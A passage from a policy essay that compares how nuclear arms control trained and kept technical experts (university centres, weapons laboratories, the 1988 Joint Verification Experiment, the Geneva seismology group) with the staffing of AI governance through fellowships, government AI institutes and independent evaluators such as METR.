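Of the centres that Ford funded, Harvard's flourished, and the Belfer family gave it a new endowment in 1997. Cornell's survived on much less. Harvard received over seven times as much money, which may fully explain the difference, but its administrators also wanted a centre for their own reasons. The Harvard Crimson reported that it would be the first of six major research centres at the Kennedy School of Government. Allison, who was about to become the school's dean, said the most significant thing about Ford's 1977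 grant was the push it would give to the other centres. Cornell let modest promises lapse. It had agreed to add $250,000 to Ford's $500,000 endowment and then contribute $30,000 a year, rising over time. It never paid the annual contribution, although it did provide some office space and administrative help.

Independence from the government's immediate needs seems to have mattered too. Kendall's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes an associate dean who was pleased that the centre would no longer have to do "job shop" contract studies for the government. Scholars with secure funding could also oppose official policy. In the 1980s physicists at Cornell, some with support from the MacArthur Foundation, criticised President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles and, with colleagues at Illinois, organised a boycott of research on it.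 By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the 20 leading US departments had pledged not to take part.

The centres also drew on people with inside experience. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the atomic bomb project, was a professor at Cornell and a consultant to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Franklin Long, the chemist who founded Cornell's programme in 1970, had been an assistant director of the government's arms control agency. People also moved from the centres into government. Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford both became secretary of defense. So, as far as anyone can tell, the method worked where a willing university had long-term, unrestricted funding and teachers with inside experience, and where the government hired from it.

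AI governance already has some of this. Universities now run policy centres that work on AI, and two critics of the nuclear model work at such centres, Kahn as an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Horowitz as director of Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Inside experience is harder to supply. A professor can study openly released models, many of which Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 were only one generation behind the best, but would need a frontier developer's permission to examine the best models as closely as Bethe could examine a weapons design. Independence is also less secure. FIIA observes that AI's expert communities are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists in government programmes were. A centre might take research contracts from the companies it is supposed to examine, as the AI equivalent of "job shop"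 studies.

Partial replacements exist for each missing condition. Company researchers could teach at a centre for two years with a guaranteed right to publish, and former staff of a government AI institute could bring experience of testing models. An endowment would give a centre some protection from companies and from changes in a foundation's priorities, but it buys less than a funder may expect. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation gave $1 million to support one nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity (*Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*). On those terms, $10 million could support an average of five fellows a year, with nothing left for their teachers, and people with AI skills would probably cost more. Governments could pay instead. State-supported peace research institutes in cities such as Oslo and Stockholm kept going after the Cold War,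 when most large American foundations lost interest in security. But a centre that depends on state money may find it awkward to tell ministers they are wrong.

A funder could spot failure well before it affected policy. For example, many of the universities that took MacArthur's money for new science posts spent it on existing ones, which anyone could have noticed by comparing staff lists from before and after the grant. An AI centre would be in trouble if its university had created no permanent post by the end of the first grant, if its courses still described models that developers had retired, or if most of its income came from those developers. The jobs its fellows take next are harder to interpret. If nearly all of them join frontier developers, the centre may have become a recruiting service, or it may have put careful people where the important decisions are made. The funder should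 say before the first fellow arrives which of these outcomes would count as success.

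## Expertise held by private firms instead of state laboratories

Whether it matters that a fellow joins a frontier developer depends partly on who else could have employed them to do similar work. In nuclear arms control, the other employer was nearly always the state. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, an article about the physical safety of scientists, Frazier (2025) writes that nuclear scientists are typically state employees who work only on their country's weapons, while AI experts mostly work for private companies and divide their time between commercial and defence products. Anyone who cites the weapons laboratories as a model therefore has to say what a laboratory gave its staff and whether another employer could give them the same.

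### What the state laboratory supplied

Laboratory staff got regular practice in measuring nuclear explosions, a skill no university could have taught them. In the late 1980s the United States set off 15 to 20 nuclear explosions a year in Nevada, at $10 million to $60 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Each weapon test used between 50 and 250 diagnostic pipes and cables.

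The laboratories also offered a career outside the market, because bomb designers could not lawfully sell their skills to anyone but the state. The government rarely employed these people directly. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Even now, only about 2,000 of the roughly 62,000 people in the US nuclear security enterprise are federal employees, and the rest work for contractors, according to the Stimson Center. In the old model, it mattered much more that the state was the only customer than who employed the staff.

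Siegfried Hecker recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview* that when he became director of Los Alamos in 1986, it was hiring 400 people a year, largely for President Reagan's missile defence programme. He stopped the growth because he did not believe any organisation could find that many first-rate people each year. Governments that want to build up an AI institute quickly may run into the same limit.

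Third, a government could order its best weapons scientists to help verify a treaty. The clearest case came in 1988.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty by 1988. American opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance, and US intelligence agencies generally believed that the Soviets were cheating.

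The dispute was about the margin of error in American estimates of the size, or yield, of Soviet tests, which the United States based on earth tremors recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) explains that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two. In 95 cases out of 100, an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit would give an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all lawful tests at the limit would therefore have looked like violations. Real violations were also hard to hide for long. A single 300-kiloton explosion had one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, and two had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing so.

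The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site instead. An underground explosion drives a shock wave through the surrounding rock. For a short time the pressure is so great that the rock behaves like a fluid, and larger explosions produce faster shock waves. Los Alamos had developed CORRTEX to measure this speed. Engineers lower a coaxial cable into the ground near the bomb, the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it gets shorter. The method needs access to the test site, because the speed also depends on the type of rock. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported that Soviet officials maintained distant seismic instruments were good enough.

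In 1987 the American and Soviet governments brought senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The specialists settled on a pair of experiments, and in December the governments agreed that each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. On 17 August 1988 the United States set off a device in Nevada, and a Soviet team measured the yield with its own cable and instruments. On 14 September an American team used CORRTEX to measure a Soviet device at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Both sides used similar shock-wave methods, so each could compare its reading with the other's. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was carried out only for this experiment.

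Each side had to let the other measure a weapon's yield and nothing else, which required people who knew how bombs were built. Hecker recalls that a clever visitor could have used the instruments to learn about the timing inside the weapon, which would have revealed something of its design. A diplomat, or a seismologist who had never worked on a weapon, could not have judged which measurements were safe to allow.

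At dinner after the Nevada test, a leading Livermore scientist told the Soviet visitors that the project had no real science in it and that the scientists had done it because some politicians wanted it. The laboratories then supplied technical experts to the talks in Geneva for two more years. The treaty's new verification rules made ratification possible in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

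In Hecker's view, the treaty was "irrelevant" by then because the Cold War had ended. He and his Soviet counterparts valued the personal contact more. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, called it the main result. Later cooperation between the laboratories involved thousands of scientists, but it also depended on politics. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* notes that neither side officially marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary in 2018. The experiment is strong evidence that state laboratories could produce verifiers when governments wanted them, but weaker evidence that those verifiers made anyone safer.

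The episode also shows drawbacks of the state laboratory model. The government could forbid scientists to cooperate as well as order them to. In 1990 Hecker's staff came back from Geneva saying the Russians wanted the American laboratory directors to visit. Hecker proposed the visit to the Department of Energy several times, but in autumn 1991 the department still showed no interest. He thought officials feared punishment for a mistake more than they hoped for any reward.

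The other drawback is that the laboratories had interests of their own. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests, while the United States wanted to go on testing. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said that the country must keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX suited that policy because it is useful only where tests continue, and Lamb pointed out that it had no bearing on a complete ban. He also rejected the claim, made several times in congressional hearings, that on-site measurement was "direct" and therefore free of bias. By his account, earlier administrations had considered seismic methods precise enough, although press reports at the time said that Presidents Ford and Carter had shared Reagan's doubts.

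Lamb was a physics professor at the University of Illinois who was also affiliated with Stanford's arms control centre. He could check the government's argument because the physics of shock waves was public and he didn't work for the government. Arms control needed both government experts and independent ones like Lamb, and AI governance is short of both.

### Where AI expertise sits

Companies now produce nearly all notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI alone released 19. The developers of 80 models did not release the training code, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their performance,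 historical importance or citations, so the figures do not cover every AI model. However, a fuller count would be unlikely to show that governments build the leading systems.

In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 145 took academic jobs, Stanford HAI reports, based on a survey of university departments. Subtracting these from the total leaves nine who went to work for a government. Industry's share was 65%, or 63% if the count includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work.

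| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |

The three sectors together hired 80 more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022. Academia accounted for 66 of the increase and industry for only eight, so companies are not taking everyone. Some of the new academics may have accepted a university post because companies were hiring fewer beginners, and some will leave for industry later. Still, a fair number of people who could build AI models are willing to work outside industry for less money, and governments hired very few of them.

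Nationality partly explains why private firms, rather than state laboratories, hold AI expertise. In 2024, 55% of the people who earned doctorates related to AI software at US universities were not US residents. Federal agencies mostly hire citizens, so a US institute generally cannot hire these graduates, while a company can at least try to sponsor them for visas.

Pay is the better-known obstacle. Frazier repeats a claim by Sam Altman of OpenAI that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Altman was talking about a competitor, and Frazier calls the figure "somewhat unbelievable". Ordinary salaries are a more useful comparison. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and a successful researcher at a frontier developer can expect to earn more than that early in their career. A government institute needs to keep competent people in their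 thirties who have mortgages, but it doesn't need to outbid companies for the most famous researchers.

Governments also lack the power to give orders to private AI firms. No American official could have told OpenAI's engineers to spend two years in Geneva. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the main American attempt to impose requirements on these firms, President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests, but not to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

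Contracts could restore some of that power. Most of the people who run US weapons laboratories are contractors, and the government directs their work because it pays for it. An AI company with millions of other customers would have much less reason to accept government direction. But a government could buy something less, such as a fixed number of hours each year from the company's engineers for work on verification. Vermeer concludes from his four historical cases that governments and companies cannot avoid working together on technologies this important, and that the rules work better when officials plan for this cooperation from the start.

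### Do training programmes feed the firms?

If companies have most of the jobs, a programme that trains AI governance experts to oversee those companies may end up staffing them instead. For example, if a foundation pays for six months of training and a developer hires the best graduates, the foundation has in effect paid part of the developer's recruitment costs, and the public has gained no new inspectors.

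Few figures have been published on where fellows go afterwards, and the programmes themselves compiled most of them. One of the more detailed counts comes from MATS, a programme in Berkeley, California, that trains people in AI safety research. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people replied, 46% of possible respondents. Of the 72, 78% said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including 29% who were doing so independently. Only one respondent reported working to make AI more capable.

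These results are less reassuring than they look because "working on alignment" doesn't specify an employer. The work could be at a frontier developer, at a university or at home. An alignment researcher at a developer may make its products both safer and easier to sell. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and people who had left the field had less reason to. The older nuclear fellowships have a similar problem with categories, since "ties to national security" covers both the regulator and the arms manufacturer.

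The national figures give a rough baseline for judging fellowships. If about two-thirds of new AI PhDs enter industry, a fellowship that sends half its technical fellows to companies may be doing better than the universities they came from at keeping people out of industry. If 2% enter government, a programme that places a fifth of its fellows there is unusual, though it may have attracted people who already wanted to be civil servants.

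Defenders of company jobs are partly right that people cannot learn the technology anywhere else. Only the developers train the largest models, and someone who has never watched a training run go wrong may not know which questions to ask. The same was true of nuclear weapons. But people can learn some of the work elsewhere. METR and the UK AISI teach people to test models without first sending them to a developer, and Lamb assessed CORRTEX from a university. Company experience seems most valuable for people who will judge how a developer trains and secures its models, and less valuable for those who will write law or run an inspection programme.

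They also point out that people come back from private firms. Paul Robinson ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos and expected to become the laboratory's director. When the job went to Hecker, he left for an engineering company, and a few years later he led the American delegation in Geneva. People have made similar moves in AI. Jade Leung worked on AI governance research in Oxford, then at OpenAI, and then became the UK AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024.

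The people in these examples are all senior, and the examples don't show how many others never returned to government. Those who do return may keep shares in a former employer or remain bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The claim that people return is plausible and some good examples support it, but nobody has shown that enough of them return to staff an institute.

### Who else could employ them?

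Government AI institutes are the nearest replacement for state laboratories. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AISI, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, now CAISI, in the 2024 budget year. The British institute had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It gets around civil service pay limits by adding a special allowance, which made up about half of the roughly £145,000 it advertised for its most senior technical posts. This is far less than leading developers pay, but it is enough to attract some of their staff.

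The institutes have a conflict of interest because both sit in departments that also want their country's AI industry to grow. The US Commerce Department has described CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government. The institutes also depend on developers for early access to new models, so a director might hesitate to publish a harsh assessment. State jobs are not especially secure either. In February 2025 the US government dismissed about 350 people from the agency responsible for its nuclear weapons and then rehired them, according to the Stimson Center, whose study that agency funded. Government AI testers could face similar dismissals.

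Independent evaluators avoid some of the political pressure. METR relies mainly on donations and says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This is better than charging developers fees, which would give METR a reason to please them. But METR still depends on a few donors, some of whom have ties to the industry, and on companies that can withdraw access. Its staff can acquire much of the hands-on skill that scientists at state laboratories had, but they can't represent a government in negotiations unless one hires them.

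Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation for a fixed period, would move knowledge faster. The Stimson Center recommends more of them for nuclear security, along with rotations and exchanges. US law lets universities and non-profit organisations lend people to federal agencies, but not ordinary companies. That exclusion is understandable, because an engineer whose salary and promotion depend on a developer should not help write the rules for that developer. Sending officials into companies causes fewer problems, although the host may offer them a job. A sensible version would have the government pay the officials' salaries, keep them off decisions about the host, and require a gap before the host could hire them.

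Public compute is the most expensive way to provide practice. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol for academic researchers. The US pilot of a national AI research resource, which began in 2024, relies partly on contributions from companies, among them Nvidia and several frontier developers. These companies gain goodwill and future customers, but they can stop contributing. Public machines are closer to a teaching reactor than to a weapons laboratory. Researchers can use them to train modest models and take apart openly released ones, but not to learn how a developer built its latest system.

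A much more drastic substitute would be to rebuild the state laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse examines what it would take to make a government project for artificial general intelligence safe, without saying whether governments should start one. She would give it a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the training of new models, and a separate team to work out how to verify international agreements. Such a project would bring back hands-on work and the power to give orders, but also the weapons laboratories' conflict of interest, because the people judging whether a limit was workable would belong to the organisation it would slow down. Its first staff and many of its board members would have to come from AI companies.

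An institute with special pay rates and some public computing power, checked by independent evaluators, looks like the best of these options for most countries. It would still fall short of the old state laboratories, because neither the institute nor the evaluators can require a developer to show them a model it wants to withhold. Embedded evaluators might help with that, if developers keep their promises to admit them.

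### Who gains from placed fellows?

Fellowships that place people in government raise the worry that outsiders are buying influence over the state. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the Horizon fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows steered attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought the policies favoured by the foundation's circle, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board in return, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

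Horizon answered that it does not tell fellows what to think or promote particular policies. Host offices choose and supervise their own fellows, and a member of Congress who dislikes the advice can ignore it. The practice is also old, since AAAS has placed scientists in Washington for decades and the Carnegie Corporation helped start the Scoville fellowship. Hecker says he later learned that Carnegie had also paid for the Harvard study, led by Ashton Carter, behind the 1991 law that helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and few people now regret that a private foundation influenced it.

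These answers address the charge that fellows take orders, but they do less to address concerns about selection. A funder can shape policy without giving instructions, by paying for people who already share its view of the problem and offering them to offices that cannot afford anyone else. An overworked Senate aide will rarely turn down a free expert. Carnegie, as far as anyone knows, had no stake in companies whose missiles the law would affect. A foundation whose main donor has invested in a frontier AI developer is in a more awkward position, even if its staff act in good faith.

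Fellowship programmes can limit funders' influence by taking money from several funders with different views, publishing each fellow's host and source of pay, and barring fellows from work that affects a funder's investments. Congress could also pay for technical fellows itself. This would cost far less than one nuclear test in Nevada, though legislators have been reluctant to spend on their own staff.

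None of this means that companies have more or less influence than foundations. An office without its own experts will depend on outside ones. A firm that lobbies Congress or lends an expert to a committee also gets its views heard, and the people who criticise fellowships give such firms much less scrutiny.

### What would settle the question

Career tracking would show whether training programmes supply staff to the firms, if it continued long enough. A survey in 1987 would have recorded Robinson as a loss to the government, because he was then working for an engineering company, but by the end of 1988 he was the government's chief negotiator. Programmes should therefore follow people for at least five years, and preferably ten, and record their employers and roles. They should count an alignment researcher at a developer separately from a tester at the UK AISI.

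A tracker also needs a comparison group, ideally the applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they had similar skills and ambitions. If they entered government at the same rate as the fellows, the fellowship made little difference. A fellowship with 20 places might send four people into government one year and one the next by chance, so several programmes would have to pool their records. An outside body should do the counting, as with the national survey of new PhDs, because organisations that depend on grants have a reason to report good news.

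Governments could test whether they can evaluate models without company help by adapting the design of the 1988 experiment. A government institute and a developer would separately examine the same model, each with its own methods, and write down their findings before comparing them. The institute might, for example, estimate how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If its estimate were much lower than the developer's, it would be missing dangers that the company already knew about.

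The comparison would be rougher than it was with bombs. Lamb could state the error of a yield estimate because an explosion releases a definite amount of energy. Testers have no such figure for what a model cannot do, since somebody with more time or a better method may later get it to succeed. A record of how many of the developer's engineers the institute needed before it could start would still be useful. If the institute could not run its own tests, money for more fellowships would be better spent on permanent technical posts and the machines to go with them.

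## Training experts for a technology that changes within months

Permanent posts also give people time to learn, but how long that knowledge stays useful depends on the subject. In seismology it stayed useful for a long time. From 1976 to 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), an international body that met in Geneva, worked out how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and a few of its members stayed for all twenty years. Anyone who proposes a similar body for AI has to ask whether its members could work that slowly.

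### Twenty years of seismology

Governments had been calling seismologists to Geneva since 1958, usually for a single meeting. After one such meeting in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research institute, decided that these meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a lasting group with a clear mandate from governments. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who attended the 1973 meeting, recounts this in *The GSE Story*. Sweden proposed the group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva agreed to it on 22 July 1976.

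The mandate required the experts to specify an international system for monitoring earth tremors, including a network of stations, a way to send the data to central offices, and procedures for detecting, locating and identifying each event. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, notes in *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) that the research agenda had no connection to political negotiations and was broad enough for two decades of work. The experts carried on when talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union lapsed at the end of the 1970s. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) recorded that they had held 24 sessions under the same mandate by August 1991.

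The group's first full report, in March 1978, described a system that governments could have built straight away. More than fifty observatories would send a few measurements of every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services already used, and would send full recordings only when somebody asked about a suspicious event. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute where all three worked, say that this design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. Before then, the group tested it worldwide three times.

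| Test | Dates | Stations and countries | Data centres | Main lesson or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | 3 | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| Second | April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | 4 | The final system should have a single centre |
| Third | January 1995–early 2000 | 133 stations in 60 countries by the end | 1 | A working prototype, later moved to Vienna |

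The third test was also a training programme. Its centre in Arlington, Virginia, had about 50 full-time staff, and the United States paid its estimated cost of $30 million a year. Scientists from other countries came to work there for months at a time. NORSAR's chief analyst, Bernt Hokland, spent eight months in Arlington in 1995 and later worked for seven years as a lead analyst at the treaty's data centre in Vienna. Console says many others who trained in Arlington went on to support the Vienna system.

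Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, after the end of the Cold War made it possible. They took their list of 50 primary seismic stations largely from the third test and adopted, with slight changes, the group's proposal for 120 auxiliary stations. Few countries had shared what they knew about detecting radioactive particles, or sound waves in the air and sea, so the negotiators' experts first had to agree on what each of these methods could do. They dropped some ideas, including optical sensors, because too few people had experience with them. Without the group, they would have faced similar problems with seismic monitoring. The treaty has never entered into force, but its stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

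Much of this history comes from people who took part. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary from its first session to its last, judged that seismic monitoring led the other methods largely because of the group (Ringdal, 1996). After twenty years in the role, he had every reason to think the time well spent, but anyone can compare the station lists, and they support his judgment.

### Why the experts could take their time

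A person who understood in 1976 how to detect underground nuclear tests could still use that knowledge in 1996. An explosion sends waves through the earth at speeds that depend on the rock, and the rock under the Soviet test site had not changed. Seismologists pick out weak waves with an array, a group of instruments spread over some kilometres. A computer adds the recordings together with small time delays, which strengthens the signal and cancels most of the random background noise.

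The equipment, by contrast, changed greatly. In the 1970s the group planned to exchange readings by telex at 80 bits per second. By 1991 it was sending 3.1 megabytes a day by satellite, and the present system handles 36 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times as much. The software also had to change. The programs that sorted signals in the second test were not good enough for the third, which used a method that NORSAR had developed in 1989. The members had to learn new tools several times, but their knowledge of the subject remained valid.

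Because the subject stayed the same, corrections also accumulated. In the 1980s, some Soviet explosions looked far larger than the legal limit of 150 kilotons. NORSAR scientists compared two kinds of seismic wave from the same explosions and found that the kind analysts normally used was unusually strong at the southern end of the test site. The other kind gave estimates consistent with the limit. Old recordings also remained useful. When Norway chose a station in its south for the treaty network, it picked an older array over a newer, more advanced one because the older array had a richer archive of nuclear explosions. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), experts checked that archive against American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that the array had registered every test.

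Stable physics was necessary, but so was continued government funding, which was uneven. In 1976 ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the Vela programme, cut the large Norwegian array from 22 clusters of instruments to seven. NORSAR used the spare instruments for experiments that led to a new type of small array, which other countries copied. NORSAR also began to sell its skills elsewhere, assessing earthquake risk for a Swedish nuclear power station and modelling rock for oil exploration.

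### How fast AI moves

AI changes quickly, and the best-known measure of its pace is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

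METR estimated early on that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Several 2026 estimates are close to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November update. If the horizon doubles every four months, a ten-month fellowship spans 2.5 doublings and a five-year doctorate spans 15. The table shows how many doublings occur during programmes that train people for policy work, at both the four-month and seven-month rates.

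| Programme | Length in months | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Growth at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI fellowship | about 3 | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | 10 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| AAAS fellowship | 12 | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Horizon fellowship | up to 24 | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |
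| Doctorate | 60 | 15 | 32,768 times | about 380 times |

These figures illustrate the mismatch between the speed of training and the speed of AI progress, and they are not forecasts. The last row assumes that the doubling never slows. Models that could do a week's work when a student enrolled would then, by graduation, be finishing tasks that would take a person more than 600 years, which nobody could test against a person. A doubling means that the models an expert studied at the start of a course may be poor guides to the ones in use at the end, not that half of the expert's knowledge is wrong.

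METR had trouble measuring the time horizons of the strongest models for most of 2026. It released a larger set of tasks on 29 January, but by its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) the new set was "nearly saturated", and METR needed still longer tasks to tell the strongest models apart. On its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR came to describe readings above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks. It also says there that it may measure some models late and skip others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

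There is also a dispute about how much the trend means outside a test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use its models. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks the models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. This criticism seems fair and is a good reason not to plan a curriculum around any single curve.

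METR, however, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast between August and October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it acknowledged that its index might exaggerate the gain. Its investigators, specialists with far better information than any fellow in a congressional office, said their view of what might slow progress had changed several times during the eleven weeks they spent on the study.

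### What ages and what lasts

Evidence from classrooms is scarce because training programmes seldom publish how much of a syllabus they replace between cohorts. Testing records are more useful. When METR (2026) introduced its January task set, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been so far behind the best models at release that new figures would probably not have changed the trend. An AI expert's archive therefore loses value in a way that NORSAR's did not, because nobody can retest a model that its developer has withdrawn.

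Knowledge of particular models and the benchmarks used to rank them goes out of date fastest. Knowledge of current safety methods probably goes next. A technique that makes today's models refuse dangerous requests may not work on their successors, and even if it does, a better one may replace it.

Skill in measurement lasts longer. METR replaced its tasks but kept rating them by the time a person needs. A student who learned why a test stops working once the best models pass nearly everything could have helped design the next one. Lamb, studying the yield of Soviet explosions, worked out how often an honest country would look like a cheat, and the same reasoning applies to any uncertain test. Hardware security also seems fairly durable. The principles of making tamper-evident devices carry over from one generation of chips to the next, though the details need study each time. But hardware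 specialists have to allow for the falling amount of compute that a given ability requires.

Knowledge of treaty procedure, law and bargaining stays useful longest. The test-ban negotiators had watched the Chemical Weapons Convention approach the 65 ratifications it needed without the two countries with the most chemical weapons. To avoid repeating this, they required ratification by 44 particular states, all of which had nuclear reactors. Ringdal and his colleagues observe that this formula lets many individual states hold up the treaty, and in 2021 eight of the ratifications were still missing. A student who learns from both mistakes in 2026 can still use the lesson in 2046, however much AI has changed.

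Someone who spends three years on a safety method that then goes out of use has still learned how such methods fail, which may be more valuable than knowing the method itself. A doctorate can therefore make sense in a fast-moving field if its question will still matter after the models used to study it are obsolete. For example, a thesis on how to estimate what a tester has missed would probably remain useful, but one on the weaknesses of a single company's 2026 model would be out of date by the time the examiners read it.

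### Ways of keeping up

Short courses work better for updating people who already have a profession than for training new experts. A three-month fellowship lasts less than one doubling, so what fellows learn about current models is still roughly true when they finish. But it has time for little except the knowledge that goes out of date fastest, and after a year a fellow with no further training may be confidently describing models that nobody uses. An AI version of the two-day biodefence bootcamp on the Hertz Foundation's list, held every four months, would take a civil servant six days a year.

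Mid-career conversion takes people who already have lasting knowledge and teaches them the rest. The GSE's members were already seismologists when their governments sent them to Geneva, and they learned diplomacy on the job. In AI governance, a lawyer, weapons inspector or measurement scientist can learn how developers train and test models, or an AI engineer can learn how officials write and enforce rules. The lawyer's expertise lasts, but they will always depend on someone else for the current technical facts. The engineer's expertise starts to go out of date the day they leave the company. A government office probably needs some of each, and should expect to send the engineers back into technical work from time to time.

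Conversion costs more per person than a graduate fellowship, because a 40-year-old official expects a full salary and a job to return to. Hokland's eight months in Arlington are a good model because he was already an expert, worked on the actual system with the people building it, and later joined the organisation that ran it. A similar placement at a government AI institute would last about two doublings, so the official would see at least one generation of models replace another, which might teach more about the pace of change than lectures would.

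A standing technical group with an open mandate would copy the GSE more directly. But AI governance lacks the most important condition that made the GSE work, an object of study that stays the same. Giving the group a lasting task, such as comparing testing methods, and letting it change which models it tests would partly make up for this. The group would also have to run exercises much more often than the seismologists did. Their global tests began in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and if an AI group waited seven years between exercises, the results of the first would have little value by the time of the second.

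Brazil and Norway have proposed a UN group, inspired by the GSE, that would train experts in many countries and develop approaches to verifying nuclear disarmament agreements that nobody has yet negotiated. It would not design a particular verification system, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), an account of a meeting at a Vienna disarmament centre. This looser mandate suits AI better than the GSE's, but the timetable is too slow for it. VERTIC was already holding workshops on such a group in 2017 and thought it could start work in the early 2020s, yet in June 2024 the two governments were still consulting others about who should belong to it and who should pay. Governments could tell that an AI group was failing if its latest exercise used only models that developers had retired, or if the institutes stopped releasing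 their best people to attend.

AI tools might also do part of the experts' work, which would let a small staff cover more models. METR's November results suggest the current limits of this approach. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are much stronger at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Evaluators can therefore delegate much of the programming, but they still have to decide what to test and whether the results mean anything. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they, too, mostly use models as assistants.

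These tools also create a training problem. Junior testers have usually learned judgement by doing routine work beside someone experienced, and routine work is what the tools do best. A programme that lets its fellows hand all of that work to the tools may produce people who can't tell when a tool has made a mistake. An institute that uses a company's model to help evaluate the same company's next model also has a conflict of interest. It should at least keep staff who can do the evaluation without the company's model.

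### The cost of hurrying

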